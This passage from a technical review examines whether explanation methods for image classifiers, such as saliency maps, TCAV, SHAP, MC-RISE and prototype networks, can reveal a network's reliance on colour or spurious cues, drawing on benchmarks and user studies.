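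Most methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables. A suppressor is an input that has no statistical relation to the label but helps a classifier remove an unwanted influence from another input. Their example is a part of the background that captures the general lighting. It does not predict what the object is, but a classifier can use it to correct the object's appearance. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a classifier can use the pixels beside a figure to estimate and remove the noise on top of it.

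Lighting is a particular problem when the cue is colour. Suppose a classifier has to tell reddish objects from bluish ones under lamps of different tints. Let $c$ be the object's own colour, +1 for reddish and −1 for bluish, and let $l$ be the tint of the lamp, which has no connection with $c$. The camera records $c + l$ on the object and $l$ on a white wall behind it. The classifier can recover the object's colour by subtraction:

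$$F = (c + l) - l = c.$$

The wall is a suppressor because its recorded colour alone predicts nothing about the object. For a reddish object under a lamp with $l = 2$, gradient times input assigns 3 to the object and −2 to the wall, so the wall receives 40% of the absolute attribution.

Clark and colleagues would count the wall's share as an error. They consider an input important only if it has a statistical association with the label or the experimenter has built one in. They argue that users expect explanations to point to such inputs, and may draw false conclusions about what the classifier has learned if explanations point elsewhere.

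However, this classifier uses the wall, since painting it red without changing the lamp could change the prediction, so a faithful heatmap has to include the wall. A low XAI-TRIS score can therefore mean either that a method marks irrelevant pixels or that it correctly marks a suppressor.

An experimenter can distinguish a suppressor from a spurious cue by changing the colour of the wall alone, then the tint of the whole scene. Changing the wall affects the prediction in both cases. Changing the tint, as a different lamp would, leaves the corrected colour $c$ unchanged, but could change the prediction if the wall were a spurious cue.

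XAI-TRIS contains no colour, but one of its tasks raises a similar problem with brightness. Every image in this task contains the same two figures at fixed positions, and the label depends on whether both figures are changed in the same direction (both brightened or both darkened) or in opposite directions. The same pixels matter in both classes, so the mask is always the same, and even a perfect heatmap would not reveal the rule.

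### Two benchmarks from 2026

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, a May 2026 study of class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM), provides images in which colour does not predict the class. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape has a random colour, size, position and orientation, and all classes use the same range of backgrounds. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds. Since neither colour nor background predicts the label, the networks must have relied on shape.

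The study ran ten explanation methods on four networks and compared each heatmap with the mask by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two are proportional. This score penalises a map for marking only part of the shape. If a faithful map marked only the border, and the border made up 20% of a filled shape, the similarity would be $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, while mass accuracy would be 1.

The main purpose was to find which scores can be trusted when no mask exists. One common score, Average Drop, multiplies the photograph by the heatmap and measures how much the probability of the class falls. A meaningless map with a value of 0.5 at nearly every pixel scored about as well as real heatmaps, because it only darkens the photograph. Average Drop also had the weakest correlation with the ground truth. A score called ROAD, which performed better, removes the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels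 in separate runs, fills the gaps by blending in the surroundings, and compares the effects on the probability.

That result comes from networks that use shape and may not hold for networks that use colour. Replacing pixels with a blend of their surroundings can preserve an object's colour, so ROAD may score correct maps wrongly in the same way as the occlusion test with blurred patches. The benchmark does not test this, but experimenters could by relabelling the same images by colour.

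In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also removed colour as a cue by turning rendered birds into white silhouettes on black. This left 47 of the original 50 classes, because some differed only in colour and became identical. As with the coloured birds, the ground truth is the effect of removing each part of the bird.

The ranking of six explanation methods depended heavily on which score was used. Heatmaps from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed best with the true importance of the parts, scoring 0.38 out of 1, while LIME's agreed least, at 0.29. But LIME was best, at 0.93, on a score that measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from random ones. Integrated gradients scored 0.51 on that measure, close to the 0.5 of a random map. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's patches isolate the bird from the background, but its weights do not identify the parts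 that matter.

These scores apply only to shape because silhouettes have no colour. The coloured originals do not test colour separately from shape, because removing a red wing removes both its colour and its outline. Removing colour made only three of the 50 classes redundant, so a network could learn most of the original task from shape.

### One mask for two cues

All of these scores depend only on the heatmap and the mask. The mask is the same whether a network classifies red triangles by colour or by shape, so a heatmap that marks exactly the triangle gets a perfect score in both cases.

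The maps may still differ within the triangle: the colour network's map might be even, while the shape network's might follow the edges. Mass accuracy does not capture this difference, because moving attribution around inside the mask does not change its total. Rank accuracy and cosine similarity can change, but a lower score does not show that the network relies on shape, because a colour network that samples only the middle of the triangle would also score lower.

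Combining the colour channels also discards information before scoring. For many of the mass accuracy results, Arras and colleagues summed the squares of the three channel values, which removes their signs. SMERF's IOU calculation averages the channels instead, so opposite values cancel.

Experimenters could avoid the overlap by putting the two cues in different places, for example a coloured disc in one corner and a grey triangle or square in the other. If only the disc's colour varies between images, a heatmap that marks the disc implies that colour was decisive. But this inference depends on knowing that the disc's shape never varies, so it does not help a user whose classifier might rely on either the colour or the shape of the same object.

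### A colour cast over the whole image

Some colour cues have no location. Suppose all photographs of one class come from a camera that gives them a slightly warm tint, and the classifier learns to use the tint. The cue affects every pixel, so the mask covers the entire image. The attribution percentage is then

$$A(F) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|} = 1$$

for every map that is not completely blank. Zhou and colleagues note this for alterations that cover the whole image, and it is one reason why they plot their scores against the size of the region. Rank accuracy and IOU are also 1, because the top $K$ pixels include all pixels. Random values, an edge filter and a careful explanation all receive full marks.

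Correcting for chance does not help when the tint covers the whole image. Every map then scores 100%, including a random one, so the correction that was applied to SHAP's 69% would give zero divided by zero. If the tint covered only 90% of the image, the correction could be calculated, but it would test only whether the map avoids the untinted 10%.

A misleading map could even get a perfect score. If the classifier used the tint and the heatmap highlighted only the bird, all of the attribution would still fall inside the mask, but a viewer would probably conclude that the classifier had recognised the bird. The soft $F_1$ score from AttributionLab would at least be lower for this map, because its recall is low. A map with the same value at every pixel would get a perfect soft $F_1$ score, but a viewer could not tell from it that the cue was a warm tint.

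## Detecting a cue the user has not been told about

Only someone who already knows the cue can score a heatmap against a mask, and developers who inspect a finished classifier usually don't know it. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. In their 2022 study, they test whether explanations would alert her. They planted no colour cues, so their results apply to colour only by analogy.

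### Pairs of normal and reliant networks

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each task they trained normal networks and networks that relied on a tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and confirmed the difference with the spurious score. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on training images of children before puberty.

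With both kinds of network available, they could compare explanations in three ways. Let $E_r$ be an explanation from the reliant network and $E_n$ one from the normal network. Let $x$ be an ordinary image, $x_c$ the same image with the cue added, $g$ a map that marks only the cue, and $S$ a measure of similarity. Then

$$\text{known cue} = S\big(E_r(x_c),\, g\big),$$

$$\text{unknown cue} = S\big(E_r(x),\, E_n(x)\big),$$

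$$\text{false alarm} = S\big(E_n(x_c),\, E_r(x_c)\big).$$

The known-cue measure should be high, because the reliant network's map should mark the tag when it is present. The unknown-cue measure, which Adebayo and colleagues call the cause-for-concern measure, covers the case where the user has only images without the tag. If it is high, the reliant network's maps look like a normal network's, so the user gets no warning. The false-alarm measure should be low, because a high value means that an image with a tag produces much the same map whether or not the network uses the tag.

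For heatmaps, $S$ is the structural similarity index (SSIM). Adebayo and colleagues interpret values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag: known cue | Tag: unknown cue | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known cue | Blur: unknown cue | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
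| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

### A visible tag and an invisible blur

All four methods marked the tag when it was present and the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation did best, scoring 0.81, but it also had the highest false-alarm score, 0.68. This fits the earlier finding that it tends to reproduce the input image. Such a map would show the tag's sharp edges whether or not the network relied on the tag.

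A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with $g$, the map that marks only the tag. On hand X-rays, guided backpropagation scored 0.61 on this variant, 0.20 below its known-cue score. Only that difference distinguishes a network that uses the tag from one that ignores it. For the gradient, the difference was 0.09. On the dog photographs, the gradient map scored lower for the reliant network (0.71) than for the normal one (0.76). A highlighted tag in such a map is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag.

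The unknown-cue scores are harder to interpret. Three of the methods score below 0.4, which means that the two networks' maps differed clearly even on images without a tag. These scores are good by the measure's definition, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because a user with one network has no normal network to compare it with. Two normal networks trained from different random weights would also produce somewhat different maps, so a score of 0.37 does not show that the tag caused the difference.

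With the blurred background, the methods failed even on the known-cue measure. Guided backpropagation fell from first place to last, with a score of 0.13. One probable reason is that blurring removes the edges and fine detail these maps respond to, while the ground truth covers the whole background. Scores for the dog photographs were somewhat higher, at 0.29 to 0.35, but still show only weak similarity.

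### What carries over to colour

The X-rays are greyscale, and the study uses colour only as a concept for describing dogs. The blur is the planted cue most like colour, because it changes a property of the picture's own pixels, whereas the tag and the stripes are added to the picture.

The numbers do not transfer to colour cues because an object's colour and shape share one mask. A method that located the object perfectly would therefore score 1 on both the known-cue measure and the false-alarm measure.

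### Concepts and training images

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) requires the user to supply a concept, so Adebayo and colleagues could include or leave out the planted cue. For hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were regions of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. A radiologist annotated 325 images for each concept. Adebayo and colleagues fitted each concept's linear classifier 100 times to avoid relying on a concept vector that had arisen by chance.

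They compared sets of TCAV scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When they included the cue as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. When they tested only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between normal and reliant networks for any of the three cues. This does not show that the scores were the same, because the test could have missed a real difference. They judged TCAV less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

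Their results suggest that TCAV could confirm a suspicion about colour if the user thinks to test for it and the network represents colour more clearly than it represented blur. A user who tested only beaks, wings and tails would probably learn nothing about whether a bird classifier uses plumage colour.

A method called ACE avoids the need to choose concepts by hand by cutting images into segments and using these as candidate concepts. Adebayo and colleagues checked how often the planted cue became a segment of its own. The tag did in only 25% of the examples they tested, and segmentation was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Colour on an object is a further problem because any segment that contains the colour also contains part of the object's surface and outline.

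Rankings of training images by influence also depend on choosing the right test image. For a test image with the cue, more of the top-ranked training images had the cue when the network relied on it than when it did not. But a common quality score, the share of top-ranked images from the test image's class, was also higher when the network relied on the cue, so a user who checked this score would gain confidence in a faulty network. If colour predicted the class perfectly, the top-ranked images from one class would share both colour and shape, and the user could not tell from the ranking which one the network used.

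For a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise users to choose images that contain the suspected cue and request the explanation for the class associated with it. This helps users check a hypothesis about colour, but not come up with one.

### Two hundred participants and a faulty dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that recognise dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants knew in advance which misleading cues might be present. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in a control group, only the network's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

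| Explanation | Uninformed, normal network | Uninformed, reliant network | Informed, normal network | Informed, reliant network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No uninformed group conclusively rejected the reliant network. Among the informed groups, only the participants with TCAV did so, with a median of 2. TCAV may have had an advantage because it scores the suspected cue by name, while viewers of a heatmap have to work out what the highlighted pixels mean.

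Uninformed participants who saw any of the three explanations gave the reliant network a median rating of 3, one point below the control group, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. But influential images lowered the normal network's rating just as much, so they made participants more cautious without helping them tell the two networks apart. The informed SmoothGrad and TCAV groups both rated the reliant network one point below the normal one. The TCAV group stands out mainly because its ratings were lower overall.

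A recommendation is also an indirect measure of what someone has noticed. In their own pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The informed control group, which had no explanations, rated the reliant network 4 and the normal one 3. Some participants with explanations may have recognised the cue but not considered it serious.

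### Information that viewers cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that explanations are uninformative about unknown cues. They replace the human viewer with a second classifier, which takes an explanation and guesses whether the explained network relied on a planted cue. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share of correct guesses, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

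The score has a basis in information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average training error $\ell$, measured in bits, is

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS},$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from reliant networks and those from normal ones. The divergence is 0 if the two groups of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. In practice the second classifier was rarely good enough for this approximation, so Cardozo and colleagues report its accuracy.

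The networks were trained to recognise shapes in dSprites and 3dshapes, two sets of computer-generated images. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image, and 100 reliant and 100 normal networks were trained for each cue. The second classifier learned from the integrated gradients heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind. It was tested on the other 30 of each kind, with new images, so it could not succeed by memorising the peculiarities of particular networks.

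| Image set and cue | Heatmaps | Influential images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

On 3dshapes, heatmaps almost perfectly identified the networks that relied on the cue, with scores from 0.99 to 1.00. This held even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that a person could use. On dSprites, heatmaps scored from 0.72 to 0.83, and influential images scored higher.

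A map can contain information about a cue even when a person can't see any sign of it. Suppose that reliance on the cue raises the attribution of every pixel by 0.05 standard deviations. Nobody could notice this in a single pixel. But a heatmap of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, and if they vary independently, the standard error of their average is $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ of a standard deviation. The shift is then 3.2 standard errors, so a program could tell maps with the shift from maps without it about 95% of the time by comparing each map's average with a threshold halfway between the two groups' means. Neighbouring pixels in a real map are not independent, but a trained classifier can also use far subtler patterns than an average.

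Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the older measures. They constructed artificial heatmaps of pure noise, which contain no information about any network. These scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, where an ideal map scored 1.000, while their Explainer Divergence Score was 0.512. The high value is surprising, since Adebayo and colleagues put the SSIM of two random images below 0.00023. A likely cause is the constant $c$ in the SSIM formula. Where the ground-truth map is blank, one factor of the index reduces to

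$$\frac{c}{c + \mathrm{Var}(B)},$$

where $B$ is the corresponding patch of noise. If the variance of the noise is one twenty-fifth of $c$, this factor is 0.96. The known-cue measure therefore depends on how the maps are scaled, and a score means little without the score of a random map beside it.

Even the ideal heatmaps scored only 0.823 on the new measure. Cardozo and colleagues had designed them to be identical for the cue-reliant and normal networks on images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes. The second classifier scored 0.49 on those images and between 0.90 and 0.96 on the rest.

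The two studies disagree less than their titles imply. The second classifier learned from 140 networks, all trained with the same cue, whose reliance on it was already known. A developer with one suspicious network has no such collection and would need to know the cue already to create one. It is also unclear what the second classifier recognised, because training with a planted cue may leave traces throughout a network. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that it changes how the network extracts features in unrelated classes. The score shows that the maps contain information that distinguishes the networks, but not that this information identifies the cue.

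An experimenter could use the Explainer Divergence Score to test whether the usual heatmap display discards evidence that a network uses colour. They would train the second classifier to distinguish heatmaps of colour networks from those of shape networks, once with all three channels and once with the single value per pixel that viewers normally see. If accuracy were high with three channels and near 0.5 with one, the usual display would be discarding that evidence. Cardozo and colleagues did not test this, although the 3dshapes images they used are in colour.

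### Planted cues in chest X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues left out SHAP and LIME. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner tested both in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023), along with guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and a method that generates counterfactual images. They used a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They also tested Attri-Net, a network that produces an attribution map for each disease and bases its predictions on those maps.

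Their cues were a hospital tag, bright vertical lines and a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. They added a cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart, in both the training and test data. The networks' results on the test data improved as the share rose and were almost perfect at 100%, so the usual evaluation would have given higher scores to networks that relied on the cue.

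Sun and colleagues scored each heatmap by the share of the cue's pixels that were in the image's top 10% by attribution. They also correlated the heatmaps of the same image with and without the cue. This correlation should be low if the cue changed the prediction. SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both measures. SHAP did extremely well with the tag but poorly with the lines, probably because its patches can cover a small tag completely. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in bird photographs, where SHAP detected a watermark far better than a shift in hue.

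Guided backpropagation gave the cue about the same score whether or not the training data had contained it. Sun and colleagues treat this as a failure because they expect a score of 0 for a network trained without the cue. The result is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it appears, because they scored only images whose prediction flipped when they added the cue. The cue did affect the network on those images, for instance by hiding part of the heart, so a faithful map should mark it even if the network never learned it as a shortcut.

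Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing network for unwanted cues. Their scores show that SHAP can highlight a tag, and an unsuspecting viewer might well notice a heatmap that highlights only a tag. They did not test this with people, although they describe human testing as the ultimate assessment. Because they used X-rays, their results also provide no evidence on colour.

### Heatmaps and the features people mention

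Two user studies do include colour among the possible answers. In the earlier one, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 64 people with a technical background tried to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph. For each of 14 photographs, they saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

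Participants with heatmaps predicted the network's answer correctly in 60.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% for those without ($p = 0.045$). Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's errors. Across all groups, 79.4% of predictions were right when the network detected the animal, but only 36.7% when it missed one.

Participants also named two or three features they thought the network responded to. The researchers sorted the answers into features that occupy particular pixels (such as ears, legs or outline) and general attributes (such as colour, background or image quality). Pixel-based features made up 83.9% of the answers from participants with heatmaps and 54.6% from those without. For horses, colour and background came up more often in the group without heatmaps. The statistical test covers only the overall share of pixel-based features, so the observation about colour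 is descriptive.

The study gives a plausible reason for the shift. A heatmap can highlight legs or ears, but it cannot assign a general attribute such as colour to individual pixels, so it may lead viewers to think less about such attributes. The limit of two or three answers could have the same effect, because a participant who lists legs and ears has at most one answer left for colour.

Nobody established whether this network used colour to recognise horses. Participants who dropped colour from their lists may have been right to do so, and their predictions were slightly better. The result shows that heatmaps direct people's attention away from colour, but not that they cause people to miss a colour cue the network uses. Testing that would require a network confirmed to use a colour cue.

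### People looking for a known colour bias

Sixt and colleagues used a network that classified the abstract animals of Two4Two mainly by the position of their legs and to a small extent by their colour. Participants watched tutorial videos, studied one kind of explanation and rated each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network, so guessing would be right half of the time.

The simplest explanation, which served as a baseline, was a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's score, with no information about its interior. Another group saw counterfactual images. The network was invertible, meaning that it could turn its internal features $z = \varphi(x)$ back into an image, and its score was linear in those features, with weights $w$. Sixt and colleagues could therefore shift the score by a chosen amount and display the result:

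$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A third group saw concepts that a program had discovered in the network's activations. Each concept appeared as a row of example images with the corresponding regions highlighted.

The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the attributes, along with results from an earlier pilot by Schuessler and colleagues that used a similar baseline and slightly different biases. Colour and legs were relevant, and the background was not.

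| Study and explanation | Participants | Colour | Legs | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, example images | 30 | 43% | 83% | 83% |
| First study, sorted images | 43 | 48.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Second study, sorted images | 71 | 59.2% | 85.9% | 95.8% |
| Second study, counterfactuals | 62 | 82.3% | 100% | 79.0% |
| Second study, concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 18.6% |

Across the two main studies, 63 of 114 participants (55%) who saw sorted images recognised that colour was relevant, hardly better than chance. Many who missed it expected a relevant colour to separate the animals completely. As one put it, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Participants who thought in terms of probabilities coped better with exceptions.

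Counterfactuals raised the share of correct answers on colour to 82.3%, a significant improvement over the sorted images ($p = 0.033$), although Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison. But the counterfactuals also altered the background very slightly, about a tenth as much as they altered the animal's colour, and some participants concluded that the background mattered. Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted images when averaged over all five attributes.

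The study did not test heatmaps. It did test highlighted concepts, the nearest equivalent, and only 32.2% of participants shown these recognised colour as relevant. One participant noted that when a concept highlighted the animal, "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Sixt and colleagues had predicted this difficulty, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. This overlap cannot fully explain the result, because participants in this group did worse than chance on every attribute, including the legs. They seem to have misunderstood the concepts more generally.

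The colour cue was also weak, so a participant who called colour irrelevant was nearly right about the network's behaviour, though wrong by the study's standard. People might find a dominant colour cue much more easily.

### An automated search for unknown cues

A program can also look for cues that nobody has pointed out. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model agent that looks for such cues by running experiments on a classifier. The agent looks at the images that score highest for a class, proposes an attribute that might explain the high scores, and generates or edits images to test the idea. For a classifier that detects suits, for example, it can change a suit's colour and see whether the score changes.

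The agent then checks its conclusion. A separate language model writes descriptions of images of the object with and without the suspected attribute. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them. If the scores of the two groups do not differ enough, the agent returns to its experiments. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models, each built to rely on one of 18 kinds of attribute, including an object's colour. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for the attribute and lowers its score if the attribute is missing. The agent's conclusions improved from round to round, and it consistently did better than versions that did not check their own work. The agent also found that CLIP, an existing image model, recognised teachers by their classrooms, and that an existing detector for self-driving cars relied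 on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

The agent does not need a user to suspect a cue, but it can test only attributes that it proposes and that an image generator can draw. "Red car" and "blue car" are easy to propose and draw, but a slight colour cast from one camera is not, and people are also least likely to suspect that kind of cue. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which later language models have far surpassed, so such a search could now find more than the agent did.

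## Explanation methods that can name colour, and how to test them

An ordinary heatmap gives each pixel one value, so it cannot show whether a pixel mattered for its colour or for its place in an outline. Some methods vary colour separately from other properties, so they can identify colour as the reason for a prediction. They differ mainly in how much the user has to specify beforehand.

### One map for each colour

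RISE covers random parts of an image in black. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) extends it to MC-RISE (multi-colour RISE), which covers the parts in several colours and produces a separate saliency map for each colour.

MC-RISE masks each cell of a coarse grid with probability $p$ and gives each masked cell one of $K$ colours at random. Hatakeyama and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5 and used pure red, green, blue, white and black. The method then enlarges and shifts the grid as RISE does, lays it over the image and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this with 8,000 different masks.

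Let $M(i')$ be the probability of the chosen class for the masked image $i'$. The value for pixel $\lambda$ and colour $c_k$ is the average probability when the pixel has that colour, minus the average when it is unmasked:

$$S(\lambda, k) = \mathbb{E}\big[M(i') \mid \lambda \text{ has colour } c_k\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M(i') \mid \lambda \text{ is unmasked}\big].$$

With these settings, a pixel is masked with each colour in about 800 of the 8,000 runs and stays unmasked in about 4,000. Subtracting the unmasked average gives irrelevant pixels a value near zero. The original RISE has no fixed value for irrelevant pixels. Values ran from 0.016 to 0.023 in one of its maps and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another.

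A negative value means that painting the pixel in that colour would make the class less probable. Hatakeyama and colleagues suggest these readings:

| Values at a pixel | Suggested reading |
|---|---|
| Near zero for every colour | The pixel is irrelevant |
| Negative for every colour | The original texture supports the class, and colour is not decisive |
| Positive for every colour | The original texture counts against the class |
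| Negative for some colours, near zero for another | The original colour matters, and the classifier treats the other colour as similar to it |
| Positive for one colour | That colour would support the class, but the image lacks it here |

The two classifiers worked out by hand earlier show what the extra maps add. Both classify an image of a pure red object on a black background. The colour classifier sums red minus green, and the shape classifier compares luminance with a template. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave both the same heatmap after scaling. If MC-RISE masks each pixel independently and uses the raw score, the value it gives a pixel is how much a linear classifier's score changes when only that pixel is painted.

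| Fill | Colour classifier, object pixel | Shape classifier, object pixel | Colour classifier, background pixel | Shape classifier, background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.299 |
| Green | −2 | 0.288 | −1 | −0.587 |
| Blue | −1 | −0.185 | 0 | −0.114 |
| White | −1 | 0.701 | 0 | −1 |
| Black | −1 | −0.299 | 0 | 0 |

The maps now differ in more than scale. For the colour classifier, red changes nothing on the object and green lowers the score most, which matches its rule. For the shape classifier, white and green raise the score of an object pixel, while blue and black lower it. A user would probably conclude that this classifier uses colour too, although its values depend only on each fill's brightness. Fills with the same luminance as the object would prevent this mistake. The shape classifier would then score 0 for every fill, and the colour classifier would score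 −1 for grey and about −1.51 for a dark green.

MC-RISE can also miss a decision based on colour. The hand-wired network of Zhang and colleagues counts pixels of exact colours, such as one particular orange. If its reaction to unknown colours is switched off, painting over an orange pixel with any of the five fills removes it from the count. All five maps would then be equally negative, which under the suggested reading would mean that texture matters and colour does not. Adding the object's own average colour to the fills would help, because it removes texture but preserves colour.

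### A traffic sign with a missing colour

Hatakeyama and colleagues tested MC-RISE on German traffic signs (GTSRB) and ImageNet photographs. On a blue sign with a white arrow, covering areas near the arrow with any of the five fill colours lowered the class's probability, but covering areas near the rim with green or blue raised it. They concluded that the network used the arrow's form and the bluish colour around it. Most ImageNet maps were similar for all five colours.

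Hatakeyama and colleagues also used the method to investigate why the network had labelled a "priority road" sign as "no vehicles". At the centre of the sign, every fill colour except white lowered the probability of "no vehicles", while red strongly raised the probability of "priority road". They suggest that the network made the mistake because the centre lacked red, perhaps through overexposure.

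The maps show that the colour of the centre mattered, but red may be the wrong colour to name. The centre of a German priority road sign is yellow, and the five fills did not include yellow. Red may simply have been the available fill closest to yellow in its effect on the network. The supplement by Hatakeyama and colleagues includes maps with eight fills, and for one sign, red, yellow and magenta at the centre all raised the network's confidence. Painting the overexposed centre yellow and running the network again would test the explanation directly.

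### Does the colour-aware deletion score favour MC-RISE?

To compare MC-RISE with other methods, Hatakeyama and colleagues adapted the deletion test. In their colour-aware version, the lowest value among a pixel's colour maps determines both when the pixel is removed and which colour replaces it:

$$\text{order by } \min_k S(\lambda, k), \qquad \text{fill with } c_{k^*}, \quad k^* = \arg\min_k S(\lambda, k).$$

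The score is the area under the probability curve, so lower is better.

| Images | Network | LIME | RISE | MC-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 0.1324 | 0.0664 | 0.0270 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 0.1294 | 0.0627 | 0.0204 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.1146 | 0.1046 | 0.0980 |

MC-RISE's area is 59% smaller than RISE's for VGG-16 on traffic signs, but only 6% smaller on ImageNet. Hatakeyama and colleagues had expected a larger advantage on traffic signs because colour carries meaning there.

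The definition cannot apply to LIME or RISE, which have no values for individual colours. Hatakeyama and colleagues do not specify, in the paper or its supplement, how they filled the deleted pixels for these two methods. In the original deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues used constant values for every method rather than blurring, because a good classifier can often reconstruct small blurred regions from their surroundings. If Hatakeyama and colleagues did the same for LIME and RISE, only MC-RISE could choose the most damaging colour for each pixel.

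That choice can improve the score even if the method ranks the pixels no better. Suppose the classifier uses colour, and two methods both remove the ten red pixels of the hand-made example first. The first method fills them with black, and the raw score falls from 10 to 0, averaging 5 over the curve. The second fills them with green, and the score falls from 10 to −10, averaging 0. The second method appears much better even though both found the same pixels.

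Hatakeyama and colleagues let the fill vary because a test that ignores colour could not score a method higher for finding the right colour. The low scores on traffic signs are fair evidence that the chosen colours affect the network strongly, but they do not show how much of the advantage comes from a better choice of pixels. An experimenter could measure this by combining each method's pixel order with each set of fills, for example RISE's order with MC-RISE's colours and MC-RISE's order with plain black.

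A fill colour that lowers the probability of the correct class is not necessarily the opposite of the colour the classifier relies on. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that fills can add misleading evidence; for example, an oval region on a plain canvas could make a classifier answer "balloon". Similarly, a blue fill on a red traffic sign might lower the probability of the correct class by making the sign resemble a different one.

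### Masking channels instead of choosing colours

In *Randomized Channel-pass Mask for Channel-wise Explanation of Black-box Models*, Hachiya and Nisawa (2024) object that MC-RISE users have to prepare suitable colours by hand. Their masks pass or block the red, green and blue channels of each pixel at random, so the method measures the importance of the image's own channel values.

This avoids the problem of a missing yellow, but it brings back an ambiguity of the black baseline. In a pure red pixel, green and blue are already zero, so blocking them changes nothing. Blocking red lowers the hand-made colour classifier's score by 1 and the shape classifier's by 0.299. After scaling, the two classifiers' maps are the same on the red object. They would differ on a yellow object, because green lowers the colour classifier's score and raises the shape classifier's.

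### Measuring what a prototype responds to

Some networks have explanations built in. ProtoPNet learns a set of prototypes, each a small patch from a training image, and classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. The user sees the matching patches, but not why the network rates them as similar. A patch with an orange bill might match because of the bill's colour or its outline.

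Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measure this by altering one property of the image at a time:

- For contrast, they blend the image with its average grey level.
- For saturation, they blend it with its greyscale copy.
- For hue, they shift the hue of every pixel by up to a tenth of the hue circle.
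- For shape, they warp the image along a sine wave in both directions.
- For texture, they smooth fine detail with a noise filter that preserves larger forms.

ProtoPNet converts the distance $d$ between a prototype and the nearest patch of the image into a similarity,

$$g = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon},$$

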